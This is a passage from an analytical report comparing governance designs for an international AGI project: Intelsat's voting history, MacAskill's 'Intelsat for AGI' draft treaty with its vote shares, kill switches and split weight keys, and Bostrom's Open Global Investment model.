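This did not restore Europe's power to block. The European states could never hold up a decision alone after 60 days, because the three countries and the newcomers together always had at least 8.5 votes. The European states could soon lose their power to block during the first 60 days too, because the newcomers needed only about 4.4 per cent of the votes to reach 12.5 votes with the three countries. At full dilution, the newcomers could supply the 12.5 votes alone.

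Europe had some influence over how this happened, because the fourteen decisions included the financial terms for states that joined later. Still, a state that joined in 1964 because Europe had a veto could have found a few years later that Europe had lost it, although the voting rule had not changed. Prospective members of an AGI project should therefore test its voting thresholds against the membership they expect later, as well as the founding membership.

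### What COMSAT added to the American votes

The committee governed Intelsat, and the agreement named COMSAT to manage the design, construction and operation of the satellites. COMSAT also cast the American votes on the committee. It was a private company whose shares were divided equally between telecommunications carriers and the general public, and the US president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

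As manager, COMSAT drew up the annual programmes and budgets, recommended the type of satellite and normally chose the contractors. The committee had to approve any contract above $500,000, but it relied on COMSAT's evaluation of the bids. Members could nominate technicians to help assess designs, and the committee selected from them with COMSAT's agreement. Any representative could demand the information they needed to do their job. The other members could reject a recommendation, but they would have found it hard to develop an alternative.

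In principle the committee instructed COMSAT, the manager, but an ordinary instruction needed a majority of the votes, which COMSAT held. The other members therefore could not order COMSAT to do anything it opposed. They also could not dismiss it, because the agreement named it as manager. They had more control over its fee, which was one of the fourteen decisions.

The US government could also influence COMSAT. The Secretary of State supervised its relations with foreign governments and international bodies, according to The IT Law Wiki. In a formerly secret document from the National Archives, officials discuss what voting instructions to give COMSAT on a European proposal for regional satellites.

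The United States also controlled members' access to launches. Forethought's timeline lists a 1965 directive that prohibited launching non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States, and Europe did not have its own satellite launcher until 1979. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. Intelsat gave its members free use of inventions from its contracts, but only for equipment in Intelsat's own system, so membership did not give them the technology for a rival system.

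In an AGI project, the laboratory that trains the model would be in a position like COMSAT's in Intelsat. Its staff would design the training runs, carry out many of the tests and explain the results to the governments. If one member controlled both the laboratory and most of the votes, the others would need their own technical staff on site, as Britain had in the F-35 programme.

### The rules from 1973

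The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) contains the definitive rules. It opened for signature in August 1971, took effect on 12 February 1973, and divided the committee's work among three bodies.

| Body | Members | Votes needed on matters of substance | Main powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assembly of Parties | States | Two thirds of those present and voting, with one vote each | Amending the agreement; giving views on general policy |
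| Meeting of Signatories | Governments or the telecommunications bodies they chose | Two thirds of those present and voting, with one vote each | General rules on access, capacity and charges |
| Board of Governors | About 20 governors for the larger users, plus up to five for regional groups | Two thirds of the weighted votes, from at least four governors; or all governors except three, whatever their votes | Building and running the satellites; budgets and contracts |

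The text in the United Nations Treaty Series gives each signatory one vote in the Meeting of Signatories, although Forethought describes the Meeting as voting by usage. Only the Board used weighted votes, which now depended mainly on each member's actual international use of the satellites. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of these votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally.

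The second way of passing a motion on the Board was at least as important as the 40 per cent cap. With the cap alone, the United States would have had a veto if it held 40 per cent, because the other governors' 60 per cent was less than two thirds. But on a board of 20, any 17 governors could pass a motion regardless of their weighted votes, so the United States needed three other governors to help it block one. Small members couldn't block much alone either, because blocking a motion took at least four governors with more than a third of the votes.

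A similar rule would end A's veto in the four-member project. If all members except one could also pass a motion, B, C and D could stop a run that only A wanted to continue, which no weighted threshold above one half would let them do.

COMSAT, the American company, lost its management role more slowly than its majority, so it kept much of its practical influence for several years after the new voting rules took effect. The agreement kept it as a contractor until 1979. At first, a Secretary General could observe its major contract negotiations but could not take part in them or supervise the company. From the end of 1976 at the latest, COMSAT had to answer to a new Director General.

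The members also became freer to build their own satellites. They had to consult Intelsat first, but its findings on a separate system were only recommendations. A similar right to build AGI outside a joint project would give dissatisfied members a better alternative to staying, but it would also bring back the race that the project is supposed to prevent.

### Where the analogy with AGI fails

Forethought's report defines AGI as one or more models that perform as well as the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. It discusses several differences between building AGI and building satellites, and concludes that they don't undermine the analogy.

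AGI could be worth far more than satellite communications. The report puts today's satellite market at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion. Larger benefits could make an agreement easier to reach, because even a small share would be valuable. They would also make it more important to share benefits with countries outside the project.

AGI would also have more important military uses than Intelsat's satellites, so the United States might be less willing to share the technology, and its export laws could make sharing difficult. Forethought suggests limiting membership to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, or giving full technical access only to a few founders.

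Limiting membership to the Five Eyes conflicts with another part of the report. Forethought thinks allies would have more bargaining power than in 1964, mainly because the United States depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands for chipmaking. A Five Eyes group would be easier to trust, but it would exclude both of these countries, the partners best able to demand a real share of the votes.

The US government paid for much of the early satellite research and had a monopoly on American launchers, but private companies lead AGI development. Forethought expects this could make a joint project harder to set up and run unless governments quickly hire experts. The voting rules face a further problem because an existing AI company would bring its own investors and commercial plans to the role of manager, whereas Congress created COMSAT for that role.

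The report's list of differences omits the danger of losing control of the technology, which affects members' safety more than any other difference. When a satellite failed, Intelsat's members lost money and service, and they had agreed not to hold one another liable for the loss. They had little need for a body that could halt work on safety grounds. Intelsat is therefore a useful precedent for dividing votes but offers almost no guidance on designing a safety authority.

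Forethought leaves several questions for later work, including who should join, how to weight the votes and which decisions should need a supermajority. It also asks how to share the benefits, which technologies to withhold, and whether members could enforce their commitments against a member that had gained a decisive strategic advantage. It does not claim that a joint AGI project is desirable.

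Intelsat gave more votes to countries that made more telephone calls. That was harmless, but a similar rule would be risky for AI. If votes in an AGI project depended on use of the model, influence over later deployment decisions would shift from cautious members to whichever member deployed it fastest.

### The promise to renegotiate

The founders made the 1964 agreement temporary partly because they could not foresee everything a permanent one would need to cover. COMSAT History describes a plan to renegotiate after about five years. Delaying a permanent agreement also suited both the United States and Europe. In a February 1964 position paper, included in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, American officials wrote that US bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years". They expected Europe to demand assurances about the later structure in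 return for letting COMSAT manage the interim system.

Tubby reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State* that US representatives had told Soviet officials why the United States would inevitably have the main influence at first. Forethought explains that the United States cared most about early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and was willing to give up influence later.

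The written promise was fairly weak. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. The members would try to have a new agreement in force by January 1970. The new agreement had to be open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and give every party a chance to help determine general policy. The promise did not specify future vote shares, and the interim rules continued until a new agreement replaced them.

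Delay therefore favoured the United States, which kept its majority for three years beyond the target date. The new agreement also needed approval from two thirds of the interim members, together holding two thirds of the quotas, so it could not take effect without American consent. The United States still accepted a smaller role. It needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them on their territory, and a global system without willing partners would have lost much of its political purpose.

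A similar promise would probably be worth less in an AGI project. Intelsat's interim rules lasted eight and a half years, and Forethought considers the possibility of AGI within five years. If AGI arrived during the interim period, the United States would control decisions about training and deploying it under rules that its allies had accepted only as a temporary compromise. The allies might then have little left to bargain with, particularly if the model could help design substitutes for their chipmaking equipment.

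Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to give allies later influence in exchange for early control if its dominance grows. The greater danger for allies is that the United States agrees and later has no reason to keep its promise. The promise would be more valuable if AI progressed slowly, or if the project continued to need large deliveries of chips from abroad. An interim agreement might also be better for allies than having no influence while the United States built AGI alone.

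The first treaty could reduce the risk by stating the later vote shares and the date they take effect. It could also make the project's authority to start or continue training runs expire on that date unless the members approve a new agreement. Delay would then hurt the United States as well as its allies. The clause would still need physical enforcement, since a member that held the chips and the weights could ignore it. The allies would have the best chance of getting the clause and its enforcement before they deliver the chips, while the United States still needs something from them.

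## Intelsat for AGI (2026): weighted votes and a US majority

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposed "Intelsat for AGI" in a note dated 26 January 2026. The note includes a draft treaty and gives exact vote shares, which none of the designs described so far do. MacAskill calls it a work in progress, doesn't plan to take it further and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He made the proposal concrete so that readers could find the mistakes.

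The core idea in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is that a joint project can deliver most of its benefits if countries other than the United States have real influence over a fairly small number of decisions. The United States would run everything else day to day. The list of shared decisions therefore matters as much as the vote shares.

### Nine founders and their equity

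The founders would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The Five Eyes already have arrangements for sharing secrets, and the other four have bargaining power because the chip industry depends on what they supply.

MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the founders' list to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could buy equity later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization, perhaps at a lower price in return for providing chip factories. But the project would begin without Taiwan, which could hurt it more than any other country could by refusing to supply chips.

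Votes follow equity, which Forethought's draft treaty divides into four blocks.

| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only |

MacAskill doesn't specify how the eight would divide their 15 per cent. Equal shares would give each just under 1.9 per cent. If they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would fall well short of the 1 per cent of investment that a country needs for a seat on the board of governors.

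Founders pay in proportion to their equity, so these small shares could be expensive. MacAskill estimates that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that sum by selling all its equity except the reserved 10 per cent, the eight would together pay about $167 billion, and the United States could still outvote them on any ordinary decision.

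A country outside the project is in good standing if it has neither tried to train very large models without permission nor attacked members. Half of the reserved 10 per cent of equity would go to these countries in equal amounts and half in proportion to population. If 150 countries qualified, each would get about 0.033 per cent from the equal half. The draft treaty lists "influence over the decisions" among the extra benefits of membership, so the reserved equity probably pays a share of the profits but carries no vote. However, the treaty generally ties votes to equity and explicitly excludes only companies and individuals from voting.

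Companies would provide capital, and MacAskill thinks the chance to invest would make the private sector more willing to accept the plan. He excludes them from the board to make the project more legitimate and more acceptable to governments. Because companies have no seat on the board, each share sold to a company rather than to another country gives the American votes more weight.

### Which decisions need wider support

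An ordinary decision needs more than half of the votes. If all equity holders vote, the United States has 52 votes and everyone else has 48, so it can pass any ordinary motion alone and the others can pass nothing without it. MacAskill intends this because he wants quick decisions and doubts that the United States would accept less control.

Major decisions need two thirds. In the table, the last column gives the apparent default outcome, which the draft treaty does not spell out.

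| Decision | Votes needed | If no motion passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the company that develops AGI | Two thirds | There is no developer, or the existing one continues |
| Put constraints on the model's aims | Two thirds | The model has no such constraints |
| Deploy a model | Two thirds | The model stays undeployed |
| Release a model's weights | Two thirds | The weights stay secret |
| Pass intellectual property to a company | Two thirds | The project keeps it |
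| Exclude a willing applicant | Two thirds | The applicant can join |
| Decide whether a non-member is in good standing | Two thirds | Unclear |
| Amend the treaty | Two thirds | The treaty stays the same |
| Enforce the members' agreements | Two thirds | A violation has no consequences |
| Adopt the policy that governs scaling | Two thirds | Unclear |
| Start, continue or pause a training run | Not listed, so more than half | The current state continues |
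| Approve a member's own large training run | Not listed, so more than half | The member may not train |
| Change the compute threshold | Not listed, so more than half | The threshold stays the same |

The two-thirds rule helps the smaller founders block actions such as a risky deployment, but it also lets the United States veto their attempts to restrain it. For example, MacAskill wants constraints that stop the AI from being loyal to one country or one person. Under the draft treaty, the United States could block those constraints and then write the rest of the model's instructions by ordinary majority.

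Elsewhere in the note, he describes this major decision as the choice of "alignment targets", meaning the fundamental parts of the document that sets out how the model should behave. That wording is much better for the allies, because the United States would need their agreement to give the model any fundamental aims.

The most important omission from the list of major decisions is training runs. The United States could start, continue or end one without any other member's vote, while the other members could not do so even together. An ally might argue that a trillion-dollar run must count as major, because the treaty uses the word "include" when it lists major decisions. But the list also omits rulings on what counts as major, so the United States could presumably make those alone too. Drafters could avoid this by letting any four founders declare a decision major.

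The scaling policy could fill part of the gap. Responsible scaling policies, which some AI companies have adopted, set capability levels at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. A strict policy could forbid the next run until the last model had passed certain tests. However, the United States could veto a policy it found too strict. It could also decide by ordinary majority whether a test result had crossed a threshold, unless the policy gave that decision to someone else. The draft treaty doesn't specify whether training may begin before the members have agreed on a policy.

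This matters for MacAskill's aims because the ability to pause is one of his main reasons for wanting a joint project. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that he would definitely favour slowing down once AI starts to automate AI research. His note proposes training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He would accept AGI arriving sooner as a result, in exchange for a decisive lead over competitors that would let the project stop and start. But under his voting rules, only the United States could decide to use that lead to slow down, although the other members would help pay for the project.

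A member's own training runs above the 10^27 FLOP threshold need the project's approval. Because approval is an ordinary decision, the United States could permit a run by an American company and refuse one in Germany, even if every other member objected. It could also raise or lower the threshold the same way. MAGIC has a similar conflict of interest, but in this project one government would have the deciding vote. The note's summary is stricter than the treaty. It requires members to ban all frontier training outside the project, so a government can't be sure that it could apply for permission.

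### Two thirds of which votes?

MacAskill gives two versions of the rule for major decisions. His summary requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. He probably left out the second condition by mistake, because he describes the rule as a meaningful constraint on US power, and the treaty version often would not meaningfully constrain the US.

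If all the equity is voted, the United States and the other eight founders together have 67 votes, just above the 66.7 needed for a major decision. If the eight hold equal shares, a motion with no support from outside the founding group would fail if any one of them withheld its vote. Under the treaty version, however, the United States could get the 14.7 votes it lacks from later buyers and pass a major decision against all eight other founders.

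Non-voting equity changes the result much more. If companies own the whole 23 per cent, only 77 votes remain, and the US holds 52 of them, or 67.5 per cent. The table assumes that non-voting equity does not count towards the total.

| Who can vote | Total votes | US share | Extra votes the US needs for two thirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All shareholders, with countries holding the 23 per cent | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
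| Founders and later buyers that are countries, but not countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Founders and countries in good standing, with companies holding the 23 per cent | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The United States reaches exactly two thirds of the votes when 22 per cent of the equity has no vote. If the reserved 10 per cent does not vote, companies would need to buy only 12 of the remaining 23 percentage points for the United States to reach that share.

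It could also happen on the first day, before any company has bought equity. MacAskill would sell the 23 per cent in stages to finance successive training runs, and unsold equity presumably has no vote. The United States would then begin with 67.5 per cent of the votes if the reserved equity carries votes, and 77.6 per cent if it does not. To bring it below two thirds, other countries would have to buy more than 1 of the 23 percentage points in the first case and more than 11 in the second. In the meantime, the project would have to choose its contractor, scaling policy and model constraints, so it would make some of its most lasting choices when the smaller founders had the least influence.

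The most serious case is amending the treaty, which the United States could do alone under MacAskill's draft if it held two thirds of the votes. It could change any part of the treaty, including the vote shares and the list of major decisions. At CERN, a change to the treaty requires every member's agreement.

One possible fix is to measure the two thirds against all equity, whether or not it votes. The United States could then not pass a major decision with its 52 per cent alone. But if only the founders' 67 per cent could vote, a major decision would need 66.7 per cent of all equity, and any founder with more than a third of one per cent could block it. This small drafting change would replace American control with a requirement close to unanimity. The treaty refers to a supermajority of "voting share", which suggests that only equity with a vote counts.

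The summary's version, which requires the agreement of two thirds of the founders, is a more balanced check. Six of the nine must agree, so the United States needs at least five of the other eight, however much equity anyone owns. Any four founders can block a major decision, such as the four chip-supplying countries together, or Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. When non-voting equity gives the United States two thirds of the votes, the founder requirement is the only voting rule that restrains it. The requirement applies only to major decisions, so it would not affect training runs.

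### Kill switches and divided weights

MacAskill also proposes safeguards beyond voting. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. This is meant to deter the United States from breaking the agreement, for instance by seizing the data centres once AGI exists.

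"Access" suggests that each leader could act alone. If so, New Zealand's prime minister could shut down a run that the other eight governments wanted to continue, which is far more power than the country has in any vote. If all nine leaders had to act together, the switches would fail at their main purpose, because stopping an American seizure would require the American president's agreement. Letting any three or four leaders stop the machines would avoid both problems, but MacAskill doesn't propose such a rule.

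He also leaves open whether each switch would work on every data centre or only on those in the leader's own country. If the switches were local, a non-US leader could not stop the American half of the project. The proposal has no rule for restarting the machines and does not restrict the reasons for stopping them. A leader worried about a dangerous training run could therefore use a switch designed for a political emergency, unless the host government had already disabled it.

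MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject the switches, so he offers a milder variant, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden. In the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the note, Forethought describes it as giving each founder a fraction of the project's chips and the ability to destroy them at any time if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. Each founder could then act alone, but could destroy only its own chips. If the chips were divided in proportion to the founders' equity, the eight allies would together have about 22 per cent of the founders' chips, enough to slow the project but not to stop it. Destroying chips is also irreversible, so a leader would probably hesitate to do so over a worrying but ambiguous test result.

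As the other physical check, the project would encrypt the model's weights, if the technology allows it, and give every founder a part. Decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. MacAskill suggests a method such as Shamir's Secret Sharing, which could divide the key that unlocks the weights. To require six of nine parts, a computer would choose a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, then give each founder a different point on the curve. Any six points determine the polynomial and reveal the key, but five leave every possible key equally likely.

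The United States would hold one part of the key, the same as New Zealand. No founder could unlock the weights alone, and any four could keep them locked by refusing to cooperate. The United States could block a vote to deploy the model, but it would have no veto over unlocking the weights. Any six of the other eight founders could do that without it if they had a copy of the encrypted file.

Dividing the model weights would also reduce the harm from the treaty's weaker voting rule. If the United States alone voted to deploy a model, five other founders would still have to help unlock it.

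The main difficulty is that chips need the weights in usable form to train or run a model. If the founders unlocked the weights once and left them in a data centre, its operators would have a working copy, and the divided key would no longer protect the weights. If six founders had to approve each new use, they would also control internal deployment, which the list of major decisions does not clearly cover. This would be a valuable safeguard, but it would slow down staff who want to run hundreds of experiments a day.

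Neither check is in the draft treaty. It mentions only the location of the computing power, with 50 per cent in the United States and 50 per cent on the territory "of a Founding Member country or countries". The United States is a founding member, so even this clause, read literally, would allow it to host all the computing power.

### No standing safety body

The draft treaty defines a safe model as one that the project has tested extensively to minimise the risk of losing control, and that cannot help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans, such as developing new bioweapons. A secure model is one that even a state's hackers cannot steal and that nobody could realistically alter to make it unsafe. This definition of security is hard to reconcile with the power to release weights, because people who download a powerful model could retrain it to be unsafe.

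MacAskill does not say who would apply these definitions. The contractor would presumably run the tests, and the board would judge the results when it voted on deployment. Under the summary's rule, four founders could block the deployment, but they could not order more tests or suspend the training of the next model. The board could create a safety office by ordinary majority, but the United States could later close it the same way unless the treaty or the scaling policy protected it.

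The only specialist body in the treaty is an expert committee that would decide, if necessary, when the project has reached AGI. That decision matters because the treaty is interim, and members must replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. AI could transform research and warfare well before it met MacAskill's demanding definition of AGI and the five-year period began. The treaty also has no rule for appointing the experts and no penalty for missing the deadline. If members missed it, the United States would probably keep its majority in the meantime, as it did in Intelsat.

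### The debate over a US majority

MacAskill defends the American majority mainly because he thinks it is feasible. The United States dominates AI, and he thinks the most likely alternative to a joint project is one under complete US control. By joining, the United States would share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also apply pressure, for example by withholding chipmaking equipment, supplying China instead, or starting an "Airbus for AGI", a joint rival modelled on Europe's aircraft maker. He concedes that such threats seem very unlikely today, but he expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close and fear losing all their power.

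He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the United States. The same reasoning suggests that the allies could ask for more. Adding training runs to the list of major decisions would give the allies a say over the risk that concerns them most, while leaving the United States its majority on everything else. MacAskill wants the smaller democracies to form a coalition before they approach Washington, and that coalition could sensibly demand this change.

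On LessWrong, a reader of Forethought's note called the plan a "permanent world dictatorship by Five Eyes", arguing that those countries would hold 67 per cent of the votes. In fact, all nine founders together would hold that share, and under the summary a major decision needs six founders, one more than the Five Eyes have. "Permanent" is also too strong, since the treaty is interim. The reader was right that the United States could make ordinary decisions against everybody else, but understated its power over major ones, which under the treaty version it could often make without the other four Five Eyes countries.

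In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, said people on Twitter had called the plan dystopian, since an American-led project without competitors seems ideal for a seizure of power. MacAskill agreed there was "a huge tension" and called this the main worry about such a project. He replied that if a joint project were created, the alternative would probably have been an American one, which he finds much more worrying. He argued that any single democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition, but that five are unlikely to do so together.

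The chance that all five countries became authoritarian would be about 1 in 3,000 if each had an independent one-in-five chance, but independence is doubtful because the same technology would disrupt politics in every country at once. A coalition also provides little safety if the member with 52 per cent of the votes becomes authoritarian and the others can't stop it. Under the summary's rule, four founders could block such a government from deploying a model but not from training one.

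MacAskill's argument about the model's aims is more convincing. If several governments wrote those aims together, each would want a rule that the AI must not help anyone stage a coup, so the AI would be less likely to serve one head of state. Such a rule could protect people even if a member country's politics later changed. The members would need to adopt it early, while the American government still supported it, and prevent the United States from later amending it alone.

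MacAskill has no firm view on whether a joint project is better than regulated private companies. He has grown more hesitant about a joint project because he now thinks it more likely that using AI to do AI research will speed up progress only modestly, and that companies will solve alignment (making AI pursue the aims its developers intend) for ordinary commercial reasons. Another LessWrong reader argued that private development could concentrate power at least as much as a joint project, since one company might pull far ahead. Even if several companies kept pace with each other, their chief executives might all be American and think more alike than the leaders of different countries would. This is a fair point against companies, but it supports a joint project only if the members really share power.

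#### China and the rest of the world

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he assumes the United States would refuse to include it. China could join later by buying equity, but it would get little influence for its money. Even if it bought all of the 23 per cent available, the founders could outvote it on a major decision by 67 votes to 23, or by 67 to 33 if every country in good standing sided with China. It would also have no vote in the count of founders.

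China might therefore prefer to build its own system, although the project would then cut it out of all AI-related trade. One LessWrong reader compared the plan to the Baruch Plan, which the reader thought failed because the race it was meant to prevent had already begun. MacAskill argues that if a race continued, larger training runs would give the project a lead. He accepts that a project led by democracies is less likely to include China than one run by the United Nations, and that China's absence could lead to racing or conflict. He still prefers the democratic version because he thinks it is more feasible and would need fewer concessions to authoritarian governments.

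He also concedes that the list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control. The injustice could be very large if the first project to build AGI became a de facto world government, a possibility that Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers.

In return for their restraint, MacAskill offers countries in good standing cheap but restricted access to models, a fraction of the profits, trade in AI products, a fair share of newly valuable resources and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. That promise would be hardest to enforce against the United States, which could veto any action against itself because enforcing the project's agreements takes two thirds of the votes. Countries outside the project would have no vote.

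#### Keeping the weights secret

Adding member states gives spies more chances to steal the model. MacAskill's design limits this risk by starting with nine countries, some of which already share intelligence, and by giving each only an encrypted part of the weights. The project could also require strong security from its contractors and from any member that hosts frontier work. Countries that share in the benefits have less reason to steal the model, or to build a competing one and publish it.

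These precautions make it harder for the allies to supervise the project. Officials who hold a fragment of an encrypted file can refuse to unlock it, but they cannot learn from it whether the model is dangerous. Placing their own experts in the contractor's laboratory would help, but leaks are most dangerous there, and the note does not give the smaller founders that access.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, published before MacAskill's note, starts from private investment instead of a treaty among founders. It claims that its model is more inclusive and practical than designs based on Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon.

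## Open Global Investment (2025): votes held by shareholders

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, describes a world in which one or more private companies develop AGI, investors everywhere can buy their shares, and each company's home government regulates its work. Almost anyone could buy votes in these companies, whereas Intelsat for AGI would let companies buy equity but not votes. Bostrom focuses mainly on "transformative AI", roughly AGI whose full deployment could profoundly affect the economy, the labour market and national security.

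The model is an alternative to a joint AGI project, since no group of governments sponsors the work. In a preamble to the August 2025 version, Bostrom calls it "basically the status quo". He writes that he has no great conviction about it and wants people to be able to compare it with more radical plans. He takes no side on whether there should be one company or several, whereas Forethought wants a single project with a monopoly on AGI.

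### What a share would buy

Bostrom's main example is "AGI Corp", a publicly listed US company. It might have three classes of shares, all of which pay a part of the profits. A class A share carries one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A. Classes B and C might be restricted to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and class C could go to "key parties" as founder shares. The United States could also offer class C shares to countries that help it restrict chip exports to its rivals.

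In the table, foreign investors own 60 of 100 shares, all class A, and Americans own the other 40. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration, but the choice of share classes could matter more than the number of shares.

| What the Americans hold | American votes | Foreign votes | Foreign share of the votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 class A | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| 37 class A, 3 class B | 67 | 60 | 47% |
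| 39 class A, 1 class C | 1,039 | 60 | 5% |

A foreign government that bought shares before the company settled its charter would not know which row of the table would apply. Founders will probably push for the last row. Bostrom notes that AI companies have stayed private partly to avoid losing control, and he suggests special share classes to reassure them.

Open Global Investment would let foreign governments and their citizens, including those of rival powers, buy shares, "perhaps" up to 20 per cent for any one country. The limit appears to apply to shares rather than votes, so it would not stop a country with class C shares from dominating the company.

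Many investors would not cast their own votes. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* cites an estimate that the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about 25 per cent of the votes in the large American companies that make up the S&P 500. Bostrom compares these managers to elected politicians, who also decide on behalf of many people. The comparison is weakened by the fact that savers usually pick a fund for its returns and fees. A LessWrong reader who had turned down an early invitation to invest in Anthropic recalled that the investment vehicle's manager would have held the votes.

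### Who could start or stop a model

Management would make most decisions. The company would run its own research and choose which products to develop, who may buy them and on what terms. Training runs and internal deployment would presumably count as research, so they would not need a shareholder vote, and would need a government's permission only if the law required it.

The board could overrule management. Bostrom suggests making it stronger than is usual in a large American company, for instance with more frequent meetings and its own resources for internal oversight. However, he does not require the board to approve training runs and gives no rule for stopping one, so a run continues unless someone intervenes.

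Shareholders would have slower and less direct influence. In an ordinary American company, they elect the directors and vote on matters such as mergers, but they don't manage the business. Investors who opposed a training run would have to persuade the board or replace it, and the run might be over before they could vote.

The host government has the strongest power to stop work. It could ban products it considered unsafe, or make the company stop developing more advanced models until it met certain standards. Bostrom describes this as a kind of dual veto, because either the company or the government can refuse to go ahead. Foreign shareholders would have no vote on a decision like the Fable 5 shutdown.

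Bostrom expects normal regulation to be too slow if AI advances very quickly, just as it would be for running a military campaign. He therefore suggests a close connection between the company and the host government. Officials could meet the company regularly, work inside it or sit on an oversight board, and at the extreme the two could form a public-private partnership. Such a connection would help the host government stop a dangerous run in time, but it would also leave foreign shareholders knowing much less than the host about the models they partly own.

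The table shows what foreigners could block under the basic version of the model.

| Decision | Foreign shareholders with most of the votes | Foreign governments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A training run in the United States | Can replace the directors, but perhaps too late | Can only use diplomacy or the courts |
| Sales in another country | Can elect a board that refuses to sell there | Can ban the product in their own country |
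| Deployment in the United States | Can elect a board that refuses, unless the law compels it to deploy | Can only use diplomacy or the courts |
| A US order to stop | Cannot block it | Cannot block it |

The courts would help foreign governments only in some cases. If AGI Corp were a public benefit corporation, a company with a legally defined public mission, they could sue it for neglecting that mission. They might also have rights under an international agreement.

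The August version of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* mentions "golden shares", which carry a veto or the right to make a particular kind of decision. Bostrom treats a government-held golden share as a possible form of soft nationalisation, and so as a weaker version of his model. A golden share held jointly by several foreign governments could give them a veto over deployment, but he doesn't propose one.

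The other addition is a remote kill switch. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the machines. MacAskill's kill switches have no rule about how many countries must act together. Bostrom's switches are meant to protect investors against expropriation. Six governments could presumably also use them to stop a dangerous training run, but the United States would be less likely to accept the switches if it expected that.

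### Bostrom's comparison with state-run projects

Bostrom compares his model with a "Manhattan project for AGI", which would belong to the US government alone, and with projects modelled on CERN and Intelsat. He calls the comparison brief and tentative, and does not judge every model on every criterion.

| Criterion | Manhattan Project | CERN | Intelsat | Open Global Investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
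| Appeal to AI companies | Low | Low | Some contracts, but less attractive than their own projects | High, because it is close to what they do now |
| Public money | A massive amount | A massive amount | More than many governments could easily find | Little or none |
| Setting it up | Slow and difficult | Slow and difficult | Slow, because it needs a treaty | Can begin at once |
| Who shares influence and profits | One country | More countries | Members, roughly by contribution | Anyone who can buy shares |
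| Keeping secrets | No verdict | Very hard with staff from many countries | No separate verdict | The host government can vet staff |
| Tax on the profits | No verdict | No verdict | Members could probably avoid US tax | Mostly goes to the host country |

None of the four would prevent rival projects without further measures. Bostrom concedes that China and other states might be more willing to close their own projects for a joint one than for an American company, and that a collaboration between governments could seem more legitimate. But he thinks it very unlikely that the United States and China would both give up their own efforts.

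His main objections to joint control by states are that it would take too long to negotiate, might develop AI too slowly to compete, and would struggle to keep secrets because staff could come from all over the world, perhaps with diplomatic protection. These worries are reasonable for a project open to nearly every country, but they apply less to MacAskill's nine founders or to a project that hires an existing company to do the work.

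The fairness argument favours open investment over a national project, but not over a joint one. Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock ownership and 0.96 for a US national project, even if every American had an equal stake in it, so shareholding looks slightly more equal. But if countries with a tenth of the world's population shared a joint project equally among their citizens, the same method would give 0.90. The comparison also leaves out share classes, which could make votes far less equal than wealth.

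#### Treaties and property rights

Bostrom also argues that American property law might protect foreigners better than a treaty would. The August version of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* points out that when the United States cut Britain off from atomic technology in 1946, it broke a written agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill to continue "full cooperation" after the war. Even a treaty that the Senate has ratified loses its force in American courts if Congress later passes a conflicting law. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreign owners can sue.

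Compensation does not restore control, which is a problem for this argument. In Bostrom's own example of a broken treaty, the United States guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux in 1868 and seized them less than ten years later. The Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million in 1980, but they have refused the money because they want the land. Foreign shareholders who lost AGI Corp could similarly win a large payment long after the government had deployed the model.

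The protection also has exceptions. Bostrom acknowledges that the United States has frozen or seized foreigners' assets during national security crises, which is when a dispute over AGI would be most likely. His model would need further promises not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Congress could repeal or override those promises too if they were made in treaties or ordinary laws.

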